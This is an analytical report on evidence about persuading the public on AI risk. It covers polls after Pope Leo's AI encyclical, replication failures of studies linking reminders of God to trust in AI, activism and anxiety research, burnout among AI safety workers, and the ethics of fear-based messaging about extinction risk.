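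One of the Pope's statements won 61% agreement. In *Poll*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, Scanlon described this as agreement with Leo that AI can do good as long as people protect human dignity. But the wording YouGov (2026) published says we can embrace AI to relieve suffering so long as we do not abandon "our capacity for relationship and love", and doesn't mention dignity. Few people would object to that condition, and the statement doesn't propose any limits on AI companies.

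The Pope's other statement, that AI feels no joy or pain and doesn't know from within what love or responsibility means, drew 83% agreement. Someone could agree with that statement, too, and still want no regulation.

Most respondents also agreed with optimistic statements by chief executives in the industry. 65% agreed with Google's Sundar Pichai that AI will open up ways of doing things we can't yet imagine, and 54% agreed with Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier tools did. Agreement with the Pope, at 61%, fell between the two. Respondents weren't agreeing with everything, since only 22% accepted Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% rejected it.

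YouGov didn't tell respondents who had made the statements. People who liked the Pope and people who disliked him agreed with his ideas at similar rates, and YouGov suggests that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That is a fair reading, but the poll couldn't measure Leo's influence because it didn't name him. Respondents could agree with both statements without having heard of the encyclical.

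Many people held views similar to those in the Pope's encyclical before it appeared, so he may have put into words what they already thought. Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses* (2026) quotes Jason Husser, director of the Elon University Poll, as saying that several elements of the encyclical resonated with many American adults, though far from all. His evidence came from an April survey in North Carolina, a month before the release. It found very high support for teaching human skills such as empathy in high schools, and far more opposition than support for hypothetical data centres.

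### Did opinion change after the encyclical?

The share of Americans who said AI development was moving too fast fell from 71% in YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development is moving too fast* (2026), a poll from two weeks before the release, to 65% in a poll after it. This may not mean that people became less worried about the pace of AI, because the answers to the earlier poll add up to 100% without any "don't know", while 12% chose that answer in the later one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a third figure, from February. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who was unsure.

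| Survey in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure | Too fast, among those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

After adjustment, the apparent fall becomes a rise of three points, which is small enough to be chance. The adjustment is rough, because people who would have said "don't know" may not split between the answers the way everyone else does when a pollster makes them choose. But the figures don't show a large change in either direction.

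The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July, comes closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose by 12.5 points, so the survey could detect a large change.

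Neither rise is evidence about the Pope's influence on opinion. The survey had no question about the encyclical, and much else happened in AI over those months. The survey could also have missed a real effect. If one adult in five learned what Leo had said, and it persuaded one in ten of those to want more regulation, the national figure would rise by two points, which a survey of this size can't distinguish from no change.

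The encyclical got attention. Associated Press' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) describes an Instagram video, viewed more than 3 million times, of a Catholic comedian and her friend drinking margaritas while studying a printed copy. Another viral post was a joke about "the atheism leaving my body" when the Pope talks about AI. A document of about 42,300 words rarely reaches so many people, but those who share it approvingly probably agreed with it already.

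Leo's popularity among American Catholics didn't surge after the encyclical either. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) puts his favourable rating at 84% in August 2025 and 78% in a survey that began the day after the encyclical's release. The fall can't be attributed to the encyclical, because Leo had also publicly disagreed with President Trump about the war in Iran during those nine months.

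YouGov could have turned its survey into an experiment by telling a randomly chosen half of its respondents that the first two statements came from Pope Leo. The difference between the two halves' answers would have shown the effect of his name. A fuller experiment would separate that effect from the effect of his argument by using four groups: one would see an argument for a law requiring safety tests with his name, one the same argument without his name, one a neutral text with his name, and one neither the argument nor his name. All four groups would then say whether they supported the law.

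### What legislators have done

Reports of how lawmakers have responded are favourable but second-hand. In National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Anthony Granado, who meets political leaders on behalf of the American bishops, says everyone he talks to is excited about Leo. Jason Adkins, who directs the Minnesota Catholic Conference, thinks lawmakers are intrigued. Both men work for the Church and want it to have influence, and politicians have good reason to speak warmly of the Pope to Church representatives.

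Adkins also reports that legislative staff in Minnesota asked for the conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the encyclical. This is a small action, but it is more concrete than a compliment and takes more effort.

The bills provide little evidence of Leo's influence. The Kids Online Safety Act, which the bishops support, had 76 co-sponsors from both parties but had been stuck in the Senate since 2025. Because it already had declared supporters, a vote would be a better sign of influence. Minnesota had recently required parental consent for children under 16 to open social media accounts, as its bishops wanted, but a bill they supported to ban recreational chatbots for minors had failed. Granado also saw a turning point in an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government access to models that may be a security risk, but he did not claim that the encyclical had prompted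 it.

A researcher could look for an effect by comparing Catholic legislators with others in the same party. Suppose that 40% of each group had sponsored an AI safety bill before the Pope's encyclical, and that a year later the figures were 50% for Catholics and 47% for the rest. The 7-point rise among the rest would reflect other causes, so the encyclical could explain at most about 3 points of the Catholics' 10-point rise. Even that estimate could be too high if Catholic legislators represented states where concern about AI was growing faster.

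### The climate encyclical of 2015

Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, is the closest precedent, and researchers studied its effects in three ways. Their results concern climate change, so they can only suggest what to look for with AI.

Maibach and colleagues compared American opinion before and after the encyclical and Francis's visit to the United States in September 2015. Americans, especially Catholics, had become more worried about global warming, and some said the Pope had influenced them. The researchers called this a "Francis effect". The comparison has the same weakness as the polls on AI, because months of other news separated the two surveys. Respondents' own reports of what influenced them help a little, but those who admire the Pope may credit him with a view they would have reached anyway.

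Li and colleagues (2016) also used surveys from before and after the release, but they compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who hadn't. Those who had heard of it were more politically divided about climate change but no more concerned about it overall. Conservative Catholics faced conflicting pressure from their Church and their political allies, and those who knew about the encyclical tended to resolve this by giving the Pope less credibility on climate change.

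These results are more compatible than they first appear, because an average can rise while a minority of Americans, such as conservative Catholics, moves the other way. But Li and colleagues' comparison isn't an experiment either. People who follow political news are more likely both to have heard of an encyclical and to hold their party's view on climate, so the encyclical may not have caused the division.

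Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by randomly assigning who would get a brief exposure to Pope Francis before answering questions about climate change. The exposure strengthened the belief that climate change is a moral issue. This is the best evidence of the three that a pope can affect opinion at all, since the groups differed only in what they had just seen. It is also the narrowest, because briefly seeing a popular figure during a survey is very different from hearing about an encyclical on the news, along with objections from politicians. People can also come to see an issue as moral without supporting any particular law.

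The main risk for a campaigner who uses Leo's words is therefore how conservative Catholics will respond. That risk may be smaller for AI than for climate change, because the parties are less clearly divided over AI. In the YouGov poll after the encyclical, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, so a conservative can agree with the Pope about AI without disagreeing with most of her friends.

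That could change if people came to see AI as a dispute between Leo and Trump. Leo can quickly lose Republicans in such a dispute, as the war in Iran shows. YouGov's *Pope Leo XIV's views on the Iran war* (2026) reports an April poll that asked people whether they agreed more with Leo or with Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Democrats chose Leo by 85% to 4%, and Republicans chose Trump and Vance by 66% to 10%. Catholics preferred Leo by only 42% to 31%. War is a more partisan subject than the pace of AI, and the question forced people to take sides. Still, the poll suggests that a message from the Pope would persuade Republicans better if it didn't present him as Trump's opponent.

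### Do reminders of God make people trust AI?

Some psychologists have tested how reminders of God, rather than religious messages about AI, affect people's responses to AI. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people. People thinking about God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider AI recommendations. The choices included films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

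The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which makes them notice how fallible humans are. A recommendation from a human expert then looks less reliable, and one from a machine looks better by comparison. Karataş and Cutright also considered whether people simply find God and AI mysterious in the same way, but their results didn't support this.

The findings have not replicated well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found an effect that was not statistically different from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, a replication catalogue entry, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four.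 With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.03 is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which means the average person who had thought about God would be more accepting of AI than about 52% of the people who hadn't.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the other three experiments and can't say why the results differed. Karataş and Cutright's *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) suggests that the effect might depend on whether participants properly did the task meant to make them think of God, and on what they already thought of AI. Both are plausible, since someone who types a few careless words about God has hardly thought about him, and attitudes to AI may have changed since the original experiments.

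But comparing only the participants who did the task properly with a randomly chosen control group would be misleading, because people who take trouble over a text about God are probably more religious than people who don't. A new experiment would have to make the task harder for everyone to skip, and measure their attitudes to AI beforehand.

*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan, with 168 and 120 people, in which participants wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God consistently made them feel smaller, which gives some separate support to the first step of the explanation. But feeling smaller does not show that people prefer a machine's advice, and the larger attempt to reproduce that preference failed.

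### An earlier claim about God and risk

A similar claim about God and risk-taking also failed to replicate. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people more willing to take risks, supposedly because they expected divine protection. If this were true, a preacher who warned of the dangers of AI might make a congregation more relaxed about them merely by mentioning God.

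*Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two replications of these studies, with 1,104 participants in total. Participants unscrambled words to form short sentences, and some were given sets that included religious words. The replications didn't reproduce the original effect by any of four criteria, including one that pooled the new data with the old.

All nine of the original studies had statistically significant results, which should have raised some doubt. If the effect were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all nine would detect it is about 13% (0.8⁹). With a 50% chance each, it is about 0.2%. Nine significant results out of nine can come from luck or very large studies, but they can also mean that studies without significant results went unreported or that researchers had some freedom in how they analysed the data.

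The two failed replications resemble the unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the effects of death reminders. Both sets of studies tested whether a brief prompt about something very important to people would change an apparently unrelated choice a few minutes later. The religious prompts may have been too weak to do this, but that would also be a reason not to expect much from a passing mention of God in a campaign leaflet.

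### A reminder of God is not an argument for regulation

Even if the original results on God and AI were correct, we could learn little from them about how people respond to sermons or encyclicals. Writing about God before choosing a film does not expose someone to an opinion about AI, whereas a preacher who argues from human dignity for limits on AI companies gives listeners a reason to want those limits. Their response will depend on what they think of the reason and of the preacher.

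Accepting AI advice is also a different outcome from supporting safety tests. People can take an AI system's advice about dental treatment and still want the government to test such systems, so a reminder that raised acceptance of AI advice might not change support for testing.

Feeling that humans are fallible could even help the case for regulation. A preacher could say that the engineers who build AI are human, so nobody should trust them to check their own work. But legislators and inspectors are human too, and a listener who already distrusts the government might draw the opposite conclusion. Karataş and Cutright can't settle this, because they studied which recommendations people would consider, not whom people would trust to govern the technology. Their experiments also included nothing comparable to a sermon, which can direct listeners' doubts towards either engineers or regulators.

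### Are religious people more wary of AI?

Surveys of religious people might help campaigners guess which congregations would listen. *God or the machine* (2026) reports two studies in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. In the second, the researchers surveyed 411 religious Americans about AI as a threat and examined three possible explanations: how morally progressive they were, whether they believed that God created humans in his image, and how strongly they objected to "playing God". The researchers conclude that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may partly explain the negative attitudes.

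This seems to contradict the last part of Karataş and Cutright's research, which examined the use of robo-advisers, automated services that recommend investments, among 53,563 people in 21 countries. They present this data as support for their experiments. But one finding concerns a useful financial service and the other a threat. A person may let software choose her pension fund while worrying about what AI will do to human beings, so it is unclear whether the two findings conflict.

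The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. In an experiment from *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction, so part of the link between strong faith and dislike of AI might exist because exposure to AI makes people less religious. A church message that vividly describes what AI can do might also slightly weaken the faith it relies on. But one short reading can show only a temporary change, and a sermon would present the same facts alongside religious teaching.

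None of these studies measured support for a particular AI law, and disliking AI isn't the same as wanting the government to restrict it. Religious Americans also lean Republican, and in the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 80% of Democrats. Churchgoers might therefore support regulation less than everyone else does, even if faith itself made people want more of it. To separate the effects of faith and party, a survey would have to compare more and less religious people within each party. It would also have to ask about specific measures, such as compulsory safety tests.

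## What helps people who are already worried to act?

Most experiments on AI messages measured whether ordinary readers became more worried or more supportive of regulation. Some people already think AI could end in catastrophe and feel anxious or resigned, but do nothing about it. They would learn little from another warning. Climate researchers have studied similar people for years, so the best evidence on what helps them act comes from that field.

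### Alarmed but inactive

Researchers at Yale and George Mason University sort Americans into six groups by their beliefs, feelings and behaviour on global warming. The most worried group, the Alarmed, fell from 33% of Americans in September 2021 to 26% in December 2022, according to *Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2022). Climate Advocacy Lab reports that the Alarmed and the next group, the Concerned, together grew from 47% in 2014 to 54% in 2024.

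Sightline Institute's *Climate Message Essentials for All Six Americas* (2013) says only about a quarter of the Alarmed had been active on climate issues in the past year. The Alarmed were then 16% of the population, so about 4% of Americans were alarmed and active, and 12% were alarmed but inactive. The active share may have changed since, but if it was still a quarter in December 2022, about a fifth of Americans were alarmed but inactive.

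Sightline Institute describes the Alarmed as eager to get on with solutions but unsure what they are. Climate Advocacy Lab says the Alarmed and the Concerned may respond best to messages asking them to get involved, while more doubtful groups want to hear about causes and evidence.

Not knowing what to do is only one obstacle to acting. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, held focus groups in Britain and asked a few people to keep journals. Most participants who did no environmental activism or volunteering still cared about the environment. They said they lacked time and money, had no opportunities nearby or didn't know anyone who took part. Some worried that people would think them crazy, and some felt powerless compared with governments and oil companies. Many already gave their spare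 time to other causes, such as homelessness.

A more hopeful message might help people who feel powerless, but it won't give anyone free time or a group to join. For people with practical obstacles, an invitation to a specific meeting from someone they know would probably help more than any change of tone.

### Does anxiety lead to activism?

Anxious people tend to take more action. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that, in Britain, both concern and anxiety about climate change were associated with more activism and private action. Anxiety accounted for part of the link between concern and action. A 2026 review, *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, reports that such anxiety often motivates action.

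But *Climate anxiety as a threat to adaptation* concludes that in many people climate anxiety can also interfere with daily life and with adapting to climate change, though experiments and studies over time still need to confirm this. Activism could itself cause anxiety, since activists read more about the problem and meet more hostility than other people do.

Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, examined whether activism protects anxious people from depression. They surveyed 284 Americans aged 18 to 35. Among people who took part in collective activism, climate anxiety was less strongly linked to symptoms of depression. Statisticians call this moderation, and a simple model of it is

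depression = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × anxiety + *b*₂ × activism + *b*₃ × anxiety × activism

In this model, each extra point of anxiety is associated with an increase of (*b*₁ + *b*₃ × activism) points in depression. If *b*₁ were 0.5 and *b*₃ were −0.1, that increase would be 0.5 points for someone who scores 0 on activism and 0.1 points for someone who scores 4.

Co-author Sarah Lowe suggests in Medical Xpress' *Collective action helps young adults deal with climate change anxiety* (2022) that activists feel less isolated and hopeless because they have like-minded people to talk to. In Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, she says that collective activism could serve as a treatment.

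The survey can't show that activism protects against depression, because depression may keep people out of activism. Suppose 40 of 100 very anxious people are depressed. Half of the 60 who aren't depressed join a campaign, but only 5 of the 40 who are depressed have the energy to join. Of the campaign's 35 members, 14% are depressed, compared with 54% of the 65 people who stayed away. Activism would seem strongly protective even if it hadn't changed anyone's mood. The same process would leave a smaller gap among people with little anxiety, because few of them are depressed to begin with, and this is the pattern the survey found. Having money or supportive friends could also make people both less depressed and more likely to join.

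However, *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* found that people more engaged in activism had a stronger sense of efficacy but also more worry and worse mental health.

### A year with young activists

Thompson and colleagues surveyed 151 young activists and environmental volunteers and 90 other young people three times over a year, rather than once. After six months, the activists and volunteers had gained in wellbeing, hope and social connection relative to the others, but their distress about climate change had also risen (by 5.4 points, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.4). Activists accounted for more of this rise than volunteers did. Over the next six months, distress fell again among both activists and volunteers relative to the others.

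So someone who joins a campaign to feel calmer may feel worse for a while, and an organiser who promised relief could lose that person six months in. But chance or circumstances could explain some of this pattern. The second survey took place during a very hot summer, when British climate activists were facing long prison sentences. Only 53% of participants were still answering after a year. The activists and volunteers were also already involved when the study began, so it can't show what happens when people first join.

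The results also only partly fit Lowe's explanation. Social connection was linked to greater wellbeing, as she would expect, but also to more climate distress. Having friends in a campaign may improve people's lives while giving them more reasons to think about the problem.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which Benoit and co-authors tested short climate videos on adolescents. Videos that offered nothing to do lowered hope and raised anxiety, while action-oriented videos had a protective effect. This is better evidence for giving worried people a task than any of the surveys, though the trial did not cover AI.

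### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". Although it was April Fools' Day, he seems to have meant most of it. He thought humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI, and he advised people who shared this view to stop aiming for survival, at least emotionally, and to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post is a purpose message that offers almost no hope. It resembles a religious call to duty, but it is based on honesty and reason instead of God.

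Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the log odds in bits are

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Raising *p*, the probability of survival, from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit of log-odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky writes that when the odds are terrible, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", but the same work looks like real progress when measured in bits.

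Measuring progress in log odds changes only how the work feels for someone who knows the starting odds and what each plan would achieve, because the same plan most improves both the log odds and the chance of survival. It could mislead someone who is unsure of the odds. One bit doubles the odds, which might add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival if the situation is nearly hopeless, but 17 if the odds are closer to even. Counting those bits equally puts too much weight on plans that help only in the nearly hopeless case.

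The advice assumes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when acting would still be better. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes them giving up research to lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries on pleasure. An attainable goal might keep them working. It might also help them stay honest with themselves, since they wouldn't need to believe in an unlikely plan to stay motivated.

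The main objection to the slogan "dying with dignity" is that it discourages the people it is meant to motivate. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* points out that the phrase usually refers to terminally ill patients who accept death. It suggests "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. "Outs" are the unlikely draws that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly, so she plays for those. The strategy is much the same as Yudkowsky's, but the new phrase keeps the hope of winning.

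Readers raised a good objection to this too. A card player can often work out which cards would let her win, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who can think of only one plan might assume there are no others and do something reckless. Yudkowsky's version at least encourages caution.

Neither side has much evidence about what motivates people. The post about outs mentions a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's insistence that every plan will fail, and its author is confident only that the dignity framing is bad for them personally. Both messages also suit researchers better than the general public, because a frightened nurse who reads that she should contribute a few bits of dignity still needs someone to tell her how.

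### PauseAI's advice

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* is written for campaigners and people who are becoming afraid. It says that stress can motivate people or paralyse them, and that understanding the danger may feel like receiving a cancer diagnosis. It recommends writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a community. This advice assumes that people fail to act because they feel powerless, and that an easy task and some company will get them to act.

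The climate research gives this some support. But the page only asserts that these actions "have a real impact", which may do little to convince a sceptical reader that they work. PauseAI also wants recruits, so it benefits if anxious people accept its view of what they need.

The page explains much of the public's disbelief as denial and other ways of coping with bad news. That may be true of some people, but a campaigner who assumes it could treat a reasonable doubt as a symptom and never answer it. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma and psychotherapist Ivanov say that their own pessimism biases them towards noticing coping mechanisms and wishful thinking.

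Urgency can also make people poor campaigners. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* says people drawn to PauseAI's American branch often become frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation. It argues that panic feels like seriousness but makes people "flit around" between short-term projects instead of sticking to a plan.

### Anxiety and burnout in AI safety

Many people who work on AI risk full-time still struggle, even though they have found a way to act. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed a survey of them with Luisa Rodriguez in a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, and some worked on other causes, such as animal welfare. Of those who answered, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. Few seemed to have a clinical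 disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Greenberg advises people to rest properly, follow a few trusted news sources instead of scrolling, and look for motives other than guilt. Rodriguez summarises the reasoning as being that fear evolved to prompt short bursts of drastic action, and people can't work in that state for months or years.

Greenberg also argues that constant checking keeps anxiety going. A friend of his flies regularly but is still afraid of flying, because he obsessively checks the weather beforehand. The friend learns only that flying is safe *if you check the weather*. Rodriguez raises the objection that flying is safe and AI may not be. But reading every story about AI doesn't make anyone safer, so people can stop checking without deciding that the danger is small.

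The survey can't reliably show how common these problems are, because people who were struggling may have been more willing to answer, and those who had already quit were probably missing. It also doesn't show that thinking about extinction causes the problems. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 post about the survey, argues that long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status could explain much of the strain. The commenter cites a figure of 51% for early-career academics who had considered leaving over work-related mental health, but used a chatbot to find the comparisons. If the commenter is right, longer contracts might help more than any message about hope or dignity.

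*Knowing too much alone* argues that further general messages about mental health probably won't help, because people in the field have already heard plenty. They lack support from someone who doesn't need an hour of background first. Greenberg similarly points out that a standard therapy exercise asks anxious patients to weigh the evidence for their fear, but people who work on AI risk have usually done that at length and concluded that the fear is justified.

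### Feeling calmer without giving up

Another commenter on the post about the survey observes that stress and commitment both come from the belief that the stakes are very high. A message that calms people by weakening that belief will probably weaken their commitment too. To keep them involved, it has to reduce their fear in some other way. These invented messages might all make a worried person feel better.

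| Message | Is the danger still real? | What does the listener do next? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The labs would never let it get that far." | No | Nothing |
| "You can't control what the labs do, so stop reading about it and enjoy your life." | Yes | Nothing |
| "Call your representative on the first of each month, and ignore AI news in between." | Yes | Makes one call a month |
| "You're worn out. Take March off, and come back for the April meeting." | Yes | Rests, then returns |

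The message about the labs is reassurance. The one about enjoying life is harder to judge, because it acknowledges the danger and may be good advice for someone whose anxiety is making her ill. But both hurt a campaign in the same way, because the people who hear them stop acting.

The monthly call is close to what one of the commenters recommends for people who don't work on AI safety. It keeps them doing something while limiting how much they have to think about the subject. It could also become a token act that eases their conscience. Benoit told Yale Daily News that some students in the climate research felt paralysed and said things like "I just recycle". Benoit said the gap between their worry and their actions was associated with their distress.

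All this advice about AI is based on experience, a small survey and analogies with other subjects, not on a trial with people worried about AI. Such a trial would have to follow people for months, because in the first few weeks someone told to take March off would do less than someone told to panic. A researcher who stopped counting then would conclude that panic worked better. It would be more useful to compare how many people in each group are still making calls a year later.

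## Is it right to choose an emotion for its effect?

A campaigner who knows that Roniger's fearful article raised support for a pause in AI development the most could set out to frighten people, whether or not she is afraid herself. Some people in AI safety would call this manipulation. Others would answer that every message has some tone, so she may as well choose one that helps people listen.

### The case for saying what you believe

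The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, took the first view in its 2024 communications strategy. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and to protect its credibility by not seeming weird. MIRI declined, and wrote that it was "simply telling the truth as we know it".

The ethical argument for this approach has three premises:

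1. People should decide for themselves how to respond to a danger, and they need the speaker's real opinion to do so.
2. If they become afraid because they understood that opinion, the fear is their own response to what they learned.
3. If the speaker picks the fear first and then looks for material that will produce it, she has made part of the decision for them.

She should therefore state what she believes and let the emotion follow.

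MIRI's own reasons are more practical. It thinks that other organisations already provide a watered-down message, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate action as drastic as a shutdown. It also thinks its tone has "the best chance of real success". So MIRI chose bluntness partly for its effect. Since MIRI believes what it says, its choice shows that speakers can care about what their tone achieves and still be honest.

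The claim about audiences is doubtful, because readers found Roniger's fearful article less credible than the others. A blunt speaker may therefore seem manipulative even when she is sincere.

### The case for choosing a tone

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Every message has a tone. A doctor who reads out a cancer diagnosis in a flat voice may come across as indifferent.
2. A speaker can express the same true belief in several tones.
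3. People take in some tones more easily than others, and may stop listening if they feel overwhelmed.

On this view, a speaker who picks the tone that people can take in helps them understand the truth, and doesn't deceive anyone.

MIRI's strategy gives the argument some support. In a footnote, MIRI says it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely. Moving that footnote to the opening would make the message more hopeful without changing what MIRI believes. A writer who follows the advice to "let the emotion follow" still has to decide which of her beliefs to put first.

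The second premise is the weak one, because tone also conveys information. Listeners who can't judge the technical arguments will use a speaker's tone to guess how likely she thinks a disaster is.

### Two speakers who don't sound the way they think

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance of catastrophe and tells a public meeting, "I'm hopeful that we'll get through this." She may not be lying, because people can hope for something unlikely. But her listeners will probably conclude that she thinks the danger is small, and she could have predicted that. Neither argument justifies what she said, since the second supports choosing a tone only as a way of getting the truth across.

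She could avoid the problem by giving the odds: "I think we'll probably lose control of AI if nothing changes. I'm still hopeful, because governments could stop this." Her listeners would then know what she expects and that she hasn't given up.

Another speaker puts the chance at 1% and says, "AI could kill everyone you love, and hardly anyone is trying to prevent it." She may believe every word, but people will think she expects it to happen. She could defend her alarm by pointing out that a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This is a good reason to be alarmed, but it doesn't justify hiding the 1%. She could say, "This probably won't happen, but I wouldn't put my children on a plane with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing."

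The two views still disagree about feigned emotion. Suppose the first speaker gives her 70% estimate but feels no hope, and sounds hopeful only because hopeful people volunteer more. An audience may treat a researcher's hope as evidence that she knows a way out. A defender might compare her to a nurse who stays cheerful for a patient's sake, but patients don't usually treat a nurse's cheerfulness as a prognosis.

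One check is whether a speaker could tell her audience why she chose her tone. "I've kept this calm because it's hard to think when you're frightened" probably wouldn't offend anyone, but "I sounded hopeful because it gets more volunteers" would make people wonder what else she had faked.

### When does fear fit the facts?

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when the world is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits a real danger, and hope fits a good outcome that is possible but not certain. A fitting emotion isn't always useful. Fear is fitting for someone who meets a bear, even if it makes her run when she should stand still.

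Whether fear of AI is fitting depends on evidence that experts interpret very differently. An article in New Humanist gives several of their estimates. In a 2023 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if anyone achieves it, will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, put the risk of extinction at 10% within 30 years without strong regulation. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thinks the danger is smaller than that of an asteroid strike. These estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so the experts may disagree slightly less than it seems.

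Some tones are still more fitting than others, despite the disagreement. Someone who accepts the 5% figure can reasonably feel both fear and hope, because the outcome would be terrible but will probably not happen. Neither despair nor complete calm would fit. Someone who agrees with LeCun has much less reason to be afraid. A communicator without expertise can give the range of estimates and say which she finds most convincing, so that people can see how much of her alarm depends on that choice.

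It can be wrong to provoke fear even when the danger warrants it. A person who already lies awake worrying about AI may be right about the danger, but frightening her further would be unkind and might make her less able to help.

### Are extinction warnings fearmongering?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build one, and that this race helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

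The philosopher Huw Price first replied in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and developed the reply in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already apply this principle when they treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

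Price compares the risk from AI with that of commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. The 5% in the expert survey is 500,000 times higher. Even a sceptic's estimate of one in a thousand would be 10,000 times higher than Price's limit. Price concludes that setting the danger aside requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously.

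The usual objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any project by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price thinks this is reasonable in general but not for AI, where experts' estimates of the probability are far from tiny. His reply depends on trusting those estimates at least a little, and there is no record of past cases to check them against, or to justify dismissing the danger.

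Price responds well to the suggestion that serious people needn't discuss extinction, but less well to *Nature*'s claims about the effects of discussing it, because a danger can deserve attention from governments and researchers even if frightening the public about it does harm. Roniger's results count against the claim that talk of extinction weakens the case for regulation, but they don't show whether it encourages nations to race, which seems quite plausible.

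"Fearmongering" also implies dishonesty. A scientist who sincerely says there is a 10% chance of extinction may be mistaken, but she isn't a fearmonger. The word fits a speaker who privately puts the chance at 1% and lets people believe it is much higher.

### Fear and emergency powers

Even a sincere warning could lead to bad laws. The New Humanist article warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and may regret it once the fear has passed. People who expect extinction within a few years might accept rules that officials write quickly and in private. If the danger turned out to be small, they would have given up freedoms for little benefit, and might struggle to get them back.

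The investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that fear could lead to harmful overregulation of AI. He has invested in AI companies, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. His argument does apply to MIRI's proposals, because a government could misuse the powers they call for. MIRI asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI development, and fast procedures for using them.

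The strongest answer is that early warnings make emergency powers less likely. A public that hears about a danger in advance has time to demand ordinary laws, which legislators can debate openly, limit in scope and later repeal. The European Union's AI Act went through this kind of process, with votes in the Parliament and the Council. If nobody warns the public and a disaster happens, people will be far more frightened and their governments will be unprepared.

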